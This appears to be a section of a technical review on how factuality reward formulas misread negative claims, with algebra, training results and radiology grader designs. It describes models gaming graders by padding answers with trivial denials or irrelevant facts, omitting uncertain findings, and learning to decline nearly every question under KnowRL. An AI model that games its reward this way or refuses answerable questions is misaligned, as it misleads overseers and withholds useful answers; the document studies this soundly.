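A grader's mistakes affect training through the reward formula. This section uses algebra to show when adding a negative claim raises the reward and when leaving a claim out does. The results come from the formulas, not from observed behaviour, so a model in training may or may not learn to do what a formula rewards.

### The break-even point

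Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a text and $T$ the number of all claims. The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used at Meta begins with the term $S/(1+T)$. This is factual precision with an extra 1 that prevents division by zero when a text has no claims. Suppose the model adds a claim that the verifier will judge supported with probability $q$. The expected reward rises if

$$\frac{S+q}{2+T} > \frac{S}{1+T}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{S}{1+T}.$$

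Adding a claim raises the expected reward when the claim's chance of acceptance is higher than the text's current reward, and deleting a claim raises it when that chance is lower. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true or useful.

Suppose the reward is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. If the verifier supports 10 of a text's 20 claims, the reward is 10/21, or 0.476. Adding ten negative claims that the verifier accepts raises it to 20/31, or 0.645. Deleting the ten unsupported claims instead raises it to 10/11, or 0.909. The reward almost doubles even if the deleted claims were true denials that the verifier wrongly rejected.

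The table repeats the calculation for three other formulas. The last column gives the chance of acceptance above which one more claim pays.

| Reward | Original text | Ten accepted negatives added | Ten unsupported claims deleted | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S/(1+T)$ | 0.476 | 0.645 | 0.909 | 0.476 |
| Plain precision, $S/T$ | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| $F_1@K$ with $K=20$ | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
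| $S/(1+T) + 0.1\log(1+S)$ | 0.716 | 0.950 | 1.149 | 0.400 |

$F_1@K$, which VeriScore uses to combine precision with recall measured against a target of $K$ supported claims, is the only one of the four formulas that gives a higher score for the added negatives than for the deletions. When $S$ is at most $K$, it simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, and the break-even point is $S/(T+K)$, half the current score. In the example, adding a claim with a 30% chance of acceptance raises the expected score. Once $S$ reaches $K$, recall stops growing and the break-even point rises to roughly the text's precision.

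The choice of $K$ therefore changes how much padding raises the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, $K$ ranged from 5 to 29 for biographies, depending on which models the researchers pooled. For the example text, the break-even point is about 0.51 at $K=5$ and 0.20 at $K=29$.

The logarithmic term in the last row rewards detail. It counts only supported claims, so a failed claim doesn't reduce it, and the break-even point falls. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.1 for this term; the smaller weight puts the break-even point at 0.467. Even with a weight of zero, the reward favors length, because $S/(1+T)$ grows with the number of claims at a fixed precision. A single supported claim scores 0.5, while fifty score 0.98.

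A small gain in reward can still have a large effect on training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers contain one extra accepted denial and the rewards are otherwise equal, those answers get an advantage of $+1$ and the others $-1$, whether the denial adds 0.1 or 0.001 to the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a variant without the division, so small gains stay small.

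### The supply of true negatives

Padding a biography with true denials requires very little knowledge of the person, much less than padding it with positive facts. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) describes the set of correct negative statements as "near-infinite". For example, knowing that someone was born in France is enough to correctly deny that they were born in any other country. The paper also discusses a program that learns rules such as "people born in Germany cannot be U.S. president". Applying such a rule to a knowledge base produces a huge list of people who are not president, which is correct but almost entirely uninformative.

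Anyone who collects negative statements for readers has to rank them. Arnaout and colleagues look for facts that are true of similar people but not of the subject. Several physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize, so it is worth recording that he did not. Arnaout and Razniewski (2023), in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, give "tom cruise never won the nba best player award" as an example of a denial that is true but not worth stating. A formula that counts supported claims gives the Hawking and Cruise statements the same credit.

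When Arnaout and Razniewski gave the May 2023 version of ChatGPT examples and asked it for interesting negative statements, 66% of its top five statements per subject were correct. Others were wrong, ambiguous or positive in meaning, such as "lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites". If a verifier accepted all the correct statements and no others, adding the whole set would raise the reward of the example text, which is 0.476, but lower that of a text already at 0.7.

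Padding is possible even with a perfect verifier. If a document says that someone was born in France, the verifier should accept "she was not born in Italy". A verifier that treats anything the document doesn't mention as false also accepts negative claims that nobody has checked.

### Padding, dropping and silence

Whether a formula rewards adding true negative claims or dropping them depends on how often the verifier accepts them. Vosoughi and colleagues found that verifiers accepted between 1.0% and 97.0% of true denials of findings that a checklist did not mention. At almost any starting score, adding such denials raises the reward under the most lenient verifier, while deleting them raises it under the strictest.

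A checker between these extremes can reward both padding with true negatives and dropping them. Suppose it accepts 80% of true negatives. Under $S/(1+T)$, adding more of them raises the score of a text at 0.5, while deleting them, even the useful ones, raises the score of a text at 0.9. As a model improves during training, the incentive could switch from padding to dropping even if the checker stays the same.

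None of the four formulas penalizes a model for omitting a specific finding. $F_1@K$ sets a target number of supported claims, but any true sentence can count toward it. Mentioning an enlarged heart raises the expected reward only if the verifier is likely enough to accept the claim, so a model that is unsure of an important finding may have a higher expected reward if it leaves the finding out.

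### A reward for avoiding contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replace the count of supported claims with a single yes-or-no judgement. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and retrieved documents $C(x,y)$, their binary retrieval-augmented reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and } C(x,y), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

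The paper defines a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports, but its reward doesn't require full support. Under the verifier's prompt, omitting information is not a factual error, and an answer containing information that is missing from the documents still gets a 1 if it doesn't contradict them. "I don't know" therefore gets full reward, and so does "no trial has tested this drug in children" if the documents don't mention such trials.

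Chen, Asai and colleagues chose this leniency deliberately, to penalise answers that contain errors while preserving correct answers and admissions of ignorance. They argue that a continuous score may mistakenly reward changes of style, whereas an all-or-nothing score gives no partial credit for them. Training is also two to four times faster than with VeriScore, because the whole answer is compared with the documents in one step instead of each claim being extracted and checked.

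Under this reward, padding never raises the expected score. If each claim $i$ has an independent chance $c_i$ of contradicting the documents, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \prod_i (1-c_i),$$

and every further claim multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. With twenty claims that each have a 3% chance of contradiction, the expected reward is 0.54. Deleting any ten of them raises it to 0.74. An absence claim that no document addresses has a $c_i$ of zero, so it costs nothing and earns nothing. But replacing a risky positive claim with it ("little is known about his early career") pays exactly as much as deleting the risky claim.

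A false absence claim loses the reward only if the passages given to the verifier contain a counterexample. In this design, the verifier gets eight passages from at most ten web pages, which the researchers found in advance by searching for the text of a reference answer. If the reference answer doesn't mention trials in children, the pages may not either, and a false claim that there were none would pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages may lack some information, but expect them to be enough to catch most errors.

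They rely on the KL penalty, the term that keeps the model close to its original version, to stop answers from shrinking. In theory, the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities. Suppose the original model writes a detailed answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and that half of the detailed answers contain a contradiction while none of the short ones do. With a very small $\beta$, almost only the answers without a contradiction remain, and the share of short ones rises from 10% to 18%. The penalty thus preserves detail that the original model already tended to provide, though real training only approximates this optimum.

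Other binary or near-binary rewards score declining to answer differently. If a short answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the contradiction-based reward averages $p$ for an attempt (assuming the documents contradict every wrong answer) and gives 1 for "I don't know", so attempting an answer is never better. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else always favours a guess. KnowRL, one of the methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces, gives $+2$ for a correct answer, $+1$ for declining and $-1$ for a wrong answer. An attempt then averages $3p-1$, so declining scores higher when $p$ is below two thirds.

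For long answers, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter binary test in which one unsupported sentence loses the reward. An absence claim that the source document neither supports nor contradicts should therefore earn 0, whereas the contradiction-based reward would give 1. Both tests favour shorter text, but the stricter one also gives the model an incentive to omit true absence claims.

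Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested, as a reward, the share of claims that the documents do not contradict. Padding does raise this reward. If the documents contradict two of the example text's twenty claims, the text scores 0.90, and adding ten absence claims that no document addresses raises the score to 0.93.

The reward for a hedged claim depends on the claim extractor. If the extractor discards hedged sentences, adding "possibly" to a doubtful claim removes it from $T$ and has the same effect on the reward as deleting it. The extraction prompt that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their VeriScore comparison instead tells the model to extract the factual association behind phrases such as "may be". If the extracted claim loses the hedge, a hedged claim gets the same reward as a confident one.

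### How the usual defences hold up

The full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adds a relevance bonus of 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. This limits the incentive to pad accurate texts, since a text that already scores more than 0.9 on $S/(1+T)$ cannot gain as much as 0.1 by padding. The bonus is less of a deterrent for weak texts. Five accepted denials raise the example text from 0.476 to 0.577, enough to make up for losing the whole bonus. Deleting ten true denials that the verifier rejects raises the score by 0.433, more than four times the bonus.

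**Claim budgets.** A cap of 20 claims stops the model from adding negatives but not from replacing other claims with them. Replacing the example's ten unsupported claims with ten accepted negatives gives a reward of 20/21, or 0.952, which is higher than the reward for deleting them. A fixed penalty of 0.01 per claim raises the break-even point in the example from 0.476 to 0.696. Weakly supported padding then no longer raises the expected reward, but neither does a useful negative that the verifier accepts only 60% of the time.

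*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) weights claims by importance, because many correct details in a long text can hide an error in a key claim. With weighted precision, a low weight reduces an added claim's effect on the score but does not change the break-even point. If trivial negatives have a tenth of the normal weight, ten accepted ones raise the example's precision from 0.50 to 0.52 instead of 0.67. Under GRPO, even that small gain could influence training.

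*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filters claims before the verifier sees them, because a biography of Joe Biden could otherwise get perfect precision by repeating that he is human. It drops a claim if another one entails it, so it should drop "not born in Italy" when "born in France" is also present. A list of countries where someone was *not* born would pass this step, because none of those denials entails another. CORE can also drop claims that follow from generic facts, such as that the subject is a person, and it favors claims that are surprising given those facts.

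Surprise is a poor guide to which negative claims matter in medicine. If 4% of chest X-ray reports describe a pneumothorax, "pneumothorax" has a surprise value of $-\ln 0.04$, or about 3.2, and "no pneumothorax" has a value of $-\ln 0.96$, or about 0.04. A filter strict enough to remove trivial denials would probably also remove "no pneumothorax", even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to rule one out.

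**Recall targets.** A target works better when it names the facts that an answer should contain. Wang and colleagues give each question a rubric of required and optional points. Their combined reward is

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R,$$

where $G$ is 1 if every sentence passes the strict support test, $C$ measures coverage of the rubric and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. Required points make up 0.8 of $C$, so with eight of them, covering one more adds 0.04 to the reward. Suppose the rest of the answer has a 40% chance of passing the support test. Adding a negative that the verifier accepts with probability $q$ then costs $0.2(1-q)$ on average. If the negative is one of the required points, stating it pays when $q$ is above 0.8. If it isn't on the rubric, it earns no coverage and can only lower the chance of passing, so padding doesn't pay unless it wins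 over the judge.

This protection covers only the negative claims on the checklist. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its checklists automatically. The method samples eight answers from the original model, checks their claims against Wikipedia, and keeps only the supported ones, excluding duplicates and unimportant items. An absence claim is unlikely to get onto such a list unless Wikipedia states or directly implies it, and omitting an unlisted claim does not lower the reward.

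One version of their reward also discourages adding a denial that is not on the checklist. Part of this reward is the average truthfulness score of the claims outside the checklist, or 1 if there are none. If the only such claim is a denial that scores 0.95, this part falls from 1 to 0.95, whether the denial is padding or the answer to the user's question.

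## What models learn when trained on rewards that misread negatives

Only training experiments can show whether models learn to add or drop negative statements as the reward formulas predict. The experiments described here measured refusals, length, irrelevant claims, stock reports and favourite phrases, but none counted a model's negated claims before and after training on a factuality score. Their evidence about negatives is therefore indirect, to varying degrees.

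### Learning to say "I don't know"

Refusals are the clearest case of a model doing what a scoring formula rewards. "I don't know" describes the writer's knowledge rather than the world, so it is not an absence claim. But like "little is known about his early career", it is safe to write on almost any subject.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced five methods of training for factuality, including KnowRL, whose reward favours declining to answer when the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. The researchers trained with this reward under several settings, and some runs began with a "cold start", a round of ordinary training on worked examples. The table shows how often the model declined to answer, as a percentage, in each fifth of training.

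| Settings | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, lower learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No cold start, lower learning rate | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| Cold start, higher learning rate | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| No cold start, higher learning rate | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The reward favoured declining in all four runs, but one model hardly ever declined and the other three ended up declining almost every question. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so if a model almost never declines, there are few refusals to reinforce. The third row shows that a rare behaviour can still become dominant if each training step changes the model enough.

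The trained model released with KnowRL showed the same behaviour on 500 short factual questions. It declined 93.0% of them, up from 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35), because the measure leaves out declined questions.

Nobody tested this here, but if absence claims work the same way, a model that already writes them often would be more likely to learn to overuse them.

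### Precision rewards and long answers

Evidence is mixed on whether rewarding factual precision makes long answers less detailed. Chen and colleagues at Meta report that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter answers, but their published comparison of rewards shows a different pattern. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

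| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

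When precision was the only reward, total claims fell by about 12%, but supported claims rose. This may be partly because the precision term, $S/(1+T)$, grows slightly with the number of claims.

The model did lose detail at an earlier stage. To prepare it for reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and trained the model on the most precise one. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. For a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they excluded pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 10%, because more factual answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

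Selecting for precision can therefore encourage models to omit claims. Some of the omitted claims may have been true denials that the verifier wrongly rejected, but the results do not separate negative claims from positive ones.

Precision alone also doesn't show when a model omits nearly everything. In the reproduction study, a method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer. FAITH first trains the model on one- or two-word answers, and that stage, not the reward, cut the average biography from 274 words to three.

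The Meta table gives stronger evidence of padding. Adding a reward for detail raised the number of supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3 but lowered the win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail reward with a relevance bonus raised the win rate above 50%, but a high weight on detail pushed it back below that, even with the bonus.

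The published examples of padding are positive statements, such as the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* prints five similar answers from its own training with the Meta reward, before the researchers added the relevance bonus. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do, such as considering the climate. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

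In all five answers, the model admits that it knows little or nothing about the subject and then pads with positive facts. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate irrelevant claims and did not count how many such claims were negative, so some of the padding in other answers could be denials.

It is also unclear how much of this padding the model learned from the reward. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written after training with the Meta reward. That was the low end of the range for the methods that write long answers, which went up to 46%. The study also used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims and recalculated precision:

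| Model | Biographies, before and after filtering | General questions, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| Trained with the Meta reward | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |

For the untrained model and the methods that write long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. Compared with the model trained with the Meta reward, the untrained model lost more precision on biographies and less on general questions. The true drops are probably smaller, because the filter removes too many claims. Where two human annotators agreed about a claim's relevance, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

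This training run also lasted only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Irrelevant claims were linked to higher rewards, which confirms the incentive to pad but doesn't show that the model learned to do so. Meta's own comparison is better evidence of learning because the training was longer and only the reward terms changed.

### Shorter radiology reports

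Radiology reports contain many denials, so making them much longer or shorter could easily change the number of denials. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) used four different rewards to train a model that writes reports from chest radiographs. All four rewards compare the model's report with a radiologist's report on the same image, rather than checking each claim against evidence.

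RadGraph F1 measures overlap in clinical terms and the relations between them. CheXbert F1 compares 14 labels extracted from each report, such as pneumonia. BERTScore and GLEU measure similarity of wording, and RadCliQ combines measures of wording and clinical content. The table shows the reports' average length in characters and their scores on two of the measures.

| Reward | Length | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
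|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 19.0 | 30.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 33.4 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 35.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 35.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 18.4 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and sharply lowered the CheXbert score. It even raised RadGraph F1 less than the other three rewards did, although the comparison is inexact because the researchers trained on one version of that score and evaluated with another. Shorter reports are not always worse, since training on RadCliQ cut report length by about a sixth and improved both scores.

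Gundersen and colleagues print no sample reports, so the missing text could have been denials, positive findings or both. The average length of 93 characters would fit a model that had stopped writing denials. It would also fit one that had fallen back on stock normal reports, such as "The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The heart size is normal.", which has 83 characters. The drop in the CheXbert score suggests that positive findings disappeared, because dropping denials usually has little effect on such scores.

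The same reward had a milder effect in *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026), which also trained a chest X-ray model on RadGraph F1. The model's F1 on the CheXpert labels rose slightly, from 47.4% to 48.0%. Two differences in training may have prevented a collapse. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was at least five times as strong, and the training data excluded very short reports.

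Guo and colleagues still rejected RadGraph F1 as a reward because it can favour nonsense. In their example, the radiologist reports no pleural effusion or pneumonia. A readable report with the same negative findings scores 50%, while a jumble of repeated words, including "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no", scores 75%. Of all the evidence on radiology rewards, this bears most directly on negation, because the jumble scores higher even though no reader could tell which "no" belongs to which finding. But it is a single example of scoring, and it doesn't show that a trained model writes this way.

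They chose BLEU-4 instead, which measures how many four-word sequences a report shares with the radiologist's. Training with this reward raised the CheXpert F1 to 50.6%. But their version of the CheXpert F1 also scores denied and unmentioned findings alike, so it can't show whether the model wrote more denials or fewer. They also tried the CheXpert F1 as a reward, but training collapsed early each time, which they attribute to the large differences in score between reports on the same image.

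Other scores can reward length. GREEN uses a language model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors in a report. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hein and colleagues as evidence that models can raise their GREEN score by writing longer reports. Gundersen and colleagues did not train on GREEN themselves. In their experiments, the two rewards that kept reports at about their original length led to the highest GREEN scores, and they suspect length was part of the reason. These findings don't show what kind of sentences make up the extra length.

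### Reports that default to normal

Models can overproduce denials even without a factuality reward. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four published models that write reports from chest CT scans. They found fluent reports that repeat a few stock texts and leave out the patient's abnormalities, a failure they call "template collapse". One model, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report for 28.9% of the test scans, and another, SAMF, did so for 20.8%. The most common normal template in radiologists' reports covered 0.8%.

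The models rarely reported uncommon findings. They detected 0% to 8.8% of cases for the rarest quarter of the 18 findings tested, compared with 19% to 30% for the most common quarter.

The study also measures how close a model's reports are to normal ones. Its Normal Bias Similarity converts each report and a set of normal reference reports into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means the same direction. The four models scored between 0.845 and 0.923, while the study's own system, CLarGen, scored 0.730. The study gives no score for the radiologists' reports, so it is hard to say how much similarity is too much. The measure also doesn't count denials. Normal reports contain many denials but also positive sentences such as "the heart size is normal".

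These models learned to reproduce radiologists' reports word by word through next-token prediction, without a factuality reward, so such a reward cannot have caused the collapse. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from the data and how the models learn from it. Most findings are absent from most scans, and signs of disease in a large 3D image can be faint, so the usual sentence reporting no abnormality is often the best guess.

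One of their tests helps separate these explanations. They tried three image encoders, the components that turn a scan into numbers for the language model. With better encoders, a simple classifier's F1 rose from 38.5% to 51.2%, but the F1 of a conventional report-writing model stayed between 18.4% and 19.3%. The report-writing model therefore missed useful signs of disease in the encoders' output, which suggests that the problem was at least partly how it learned to write, not just faint images.

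In CLarGen, a classifier first detects the findings, and a language model then writes the report from the classifier's results and similar past reports. CLarGen detected 62.8% of cases in the rarest quarter of findings, and its most common normal template covered 1.8% of scans. It differs from the other models in several ways, including the language model it uses, so its results don't show which difference mattered most.

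Such a model would be a poor starting point for training with a lenient grader, because it already writes many denials and the grader would reward them even without evidence. Rewards based on shared wording might also fail to correct the model. CT-CHAT scored higher than CLarGen on BLEU (27.7% against 20.8%) but much lower on F1 for clinical findings (18.9% against 48.6%). Any study of learned denials needs to measure how often the model writes them before reinforcement learning, or it may wrongly attribute an existing tendency to the reward.

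### A preference for "not X, but Y"

A reward can also favour negative wording as a style. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which many readers take as a sign of machine-written text. For the same amount of text, five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers.

Among the 307 of these uses that were classified, the phrase was useful in 45.9%, as when "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" answers a user who has already tried a faster CPU. In another 52.8%, it was correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X. Only four uses (1.3%) were defective, for example because they rejected something true, so the problem is mostly one of style rather than accuracy.

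Peng and colleagues tested five reward models to find out whether training might encourage the phrase. Reward models score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them and don't check facts against evidence. Each model scored original answers and copies that said "Y, not X" instead. Where the phrase was unnecessary, three of the five scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not tied. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Both versions contain the same denial, so the test shows a preference about word order rather than negation.

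A second test removed the denial of X and kept only Y. Two language models compared the versions with and without the denial, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and higher scores favour keeping it. When nothing in the context had suggested X, Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores averaged 0.630 and GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 0.519. Neither judge's preference depended measurably on whether the denial was useful. In one case, Claude called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi slightly illogical but preferred it for its passionate style.

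Such preferences may affect training. In all five open model families examined, the phrase became more frequent after training on example answers. In the two families with further training on human or model preferences, its frequency rose again. In two public training sets, the preferred answers also contained the phrase 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones. These results are correlations, because nobody retrained a model without the phrase to see what would change, and they cover only Mandarin.

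A factuality grader could encourage the phrase for a different reason. A claim extractor might split the sentence about the bottleneck into two claims, that the bottleneck is not the CPU and that it is disk I/O. If the verifier accepts both, a formula that counts supported claims gives more credit than it would for "the bottleneck is disk I/O", although the reader learns little more. The study did not test this, so its results are evidence about taste, not factual credit.

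### An experiment to isolate learned negatives

Researchers could begin with the data, code and trained models released with *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and the training code and data released by Chen and colleagues. Counting the negated, uncertain and absence claims in answers from before and after each stage of training would show whether their share changes, but not whether a misreading verifier caused the change.

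Showing that requires an experiment in which only the verifier's treatment of denials varies. Researchers could invent patients and record whether each of 40 findings is present or absent in each patient. The model would receive notes that cover only some of these findings and write a summary for a doctor with a specific question. The researchers could then use the full record to check whether every denial is true, including denials of findings that the notes don't mention.

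They would then train copies of one model with the same prompts, the same reward formula and the same penalty for moving away from the original. The copies would differ only in how a program treats the denial of a finding missing from the notes:

- **Lenient:** it accepts every such denial.
- **Strict:** it rejects every such denial.
- **Accurate:** it checks the denial against the full list.

With the reward $S/(1+T)$ and a starting score of about 0.5, denials should increase under the lenient rule and decrease under the strict one. They should also increase under the accurate rule, as long as most of the model's guesses are true. Without the accurate rule for comparison, researchers could mistake an effect of counting claims for an effect of misreading them. The number of false denials would be especially informative, since the lenient rule accepts them and the accurate rule does not.

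Another version could accept 80% of denials, with one model starting from a score well below 0.8 and another from a score above 0.8. If the first model learned to add denials and the second learned to drop them, that would be strong evidence that models respond to the formula's break-even point.

The main results would be separate counts of true denials that answer the doctor's question, other true denials, false denials, and findings that are present but omitted. A total count of negatives would not show whether a model had replaced useful denials with trivial ones. Each version would also need several runs, because the number of findings the model listed varied widely across the three runs of the checklist experiment by Vosoughi and colleagues.

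The software that counts denials should be separate from the verifier used in training, and people should check a sample of its counts. A model could learn to write "the lungs are clear" instead of "no consolidation", and a program that looks only for words such as "no" and "not" would record this as a drop in denials.

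## Building and testing a grader that handles negatives

Radiology already has a grader that handles negative statements explicitly. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a computer-written report with a radiologist's report on the same scan and counts the clinically significant errors. The system was built to evaluate reports rather than to train models, but much of the design could carry over to other subjects.

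### How RadMatch compares two reports

RadMatch first has a language model list the findings in each report separately. For each finding, the model records whether it is normal or abnormal, its wording (including any hedge), the side of the body, any change since an earlier scan, and any measurements. Under the prompt's rules, "no definite pneumothorax" is normal and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" is abnormal. The model drops remarks such as "appendix not visualized" because they describe the scan rather than the patient. This prevents RadMatch from treating them as denials, but also leaves it with no record of what the radiologist could not assess.

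Each finding also gets a rank of critical, urgent, notable or routine. For a negative finding, the rank depends on the question the doctor asked. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor ordered the scan because of a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), but routine if the doctor asked no particular question.

The second step matches findings that concern the same thing, even when they contradict each other. If the radiologist reports moderate pulmonary edema and the model writes "no pulmonary edema", RadMatch counts one error rather than a missed finding plus an invented one. A negative statement rules out only the condition it names, so "no bowel obstruction" does not contradict a report of colitis. In the last step, fixed rules and a language model grade the differences within each match. Any hedge on a critical finding counts as an error, so "no definite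 pulmonary embolism" is marked wrong if the radiologist ruled the embolism out. The main score is the number of errors ranked above routine.

### What it costs to read silence as absence

RadMatch treats any finding the radiologist didn't mention as absent. If a computer-written report adds an abnormality, RadMatch therefore counts an error, even if the abnormality is real and the radiologist left it out. It counts no error when the report denies a finding the radiologist didn't mention, even if the scan shows that finding. A model trained on this count could add denials without penalty wherever the radiologist is silent, and it would gain whenever one matched an important negative in the radiologist's report.

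Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch by padding 200 chest X-ray reports from ReXVal, a collection in which six radiologists counted the errors. Before padding, RadMatch found about 1.5 errors per report. Adding five generic statements of normal findings raised the count by only 0.08, while adding three hedged statements of abnormal ones raised it by 2.3. Repeating the whole report raised the count by 0.02, but improved the reports' scores on GREEN. RadMatch therefore doesn't reward generic denials, but it barely penalises them. The test used the same few statements throughout, whereas a model in training could learn which denials radiologists tend to make.

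Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, avoid the problem by scoring a report against the image itself. Vision models estimate the probability $p$ that each of 69 findings is present, and the report earns

$$s = \begin{cases} p - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{if it asserts the finding,} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - p & \text{if it denies the finding,} \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't mention the finding.} \end{cases}$$

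A denial gains points only when the finding has less than a 25% chance of being present, and denying a finding that is certainly present loses three times as many points as a correct denial can gain. The score also weights findings by relevance to the doctor's question, with the most relevant counting 100 times as much as the least.

RadRef still gives a little credit for true denials that nobody asked for, and it treats hedged assertions as certain. It also depends on how well the vision models read the image. On ReXVal, it ranked two reports on the same X-ray in the same order as the radiologists 73.1% of the time, close to GREEN's 73.9%. The 73.1% excludes ties, and RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 61.8% of pairs.

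### Agreement with radiologists

The table shows how closely RadMatch's error counts follow those of radiologists, measured by Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The third column gives results for a much simpler method, in which the same language model takes both reports and outputs the number of significant errors in a single call.

| Reports and errors counted | RadMatch | Single call | Radiologists with each other |
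|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, chest X-ray, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, chest X-ray, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 | not given |
| RadPref, chest X-ray, all errors | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The main advantage of splitting reports into findings is that a person can check each error, though splitting did not by itself improve agreement. In a separate audit, radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed with 75 of the 100 errors RadMatch classified as significant. They saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

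RadMatch's overall score is a poor guide to hedging errors. In MetricEval-BodyCT, the researchers' own set of 300 CT reports, 14% of the errors radiologists logged were about certainty. Two radiologists' counts of those errors agreed at 0.59, but RadMatch's overall score was almost unrelated to the counts, at 0.06. This comparison used one score per report, so it doesn't show whether RadMatch records individual hedges correctly.

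### A normal report written without the scan

Corbière and colleagues also compared report-writing models with a fixed normal report, which they drew from normal reports in the training data and used for every patient regardless of the scan. They tested 13 CT models on up to four datasets each. The models' reports had a greater number of significant errors than the fixed report in 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset, fewer in two, and about as many in one. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better, beating the fixed report in 6 of 30 combinations.

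To beat the fixed report, a model has to find more real abnormalities than it invents. The CT models correctly reported at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of the abdominal scans whose reference report describes a prostate.

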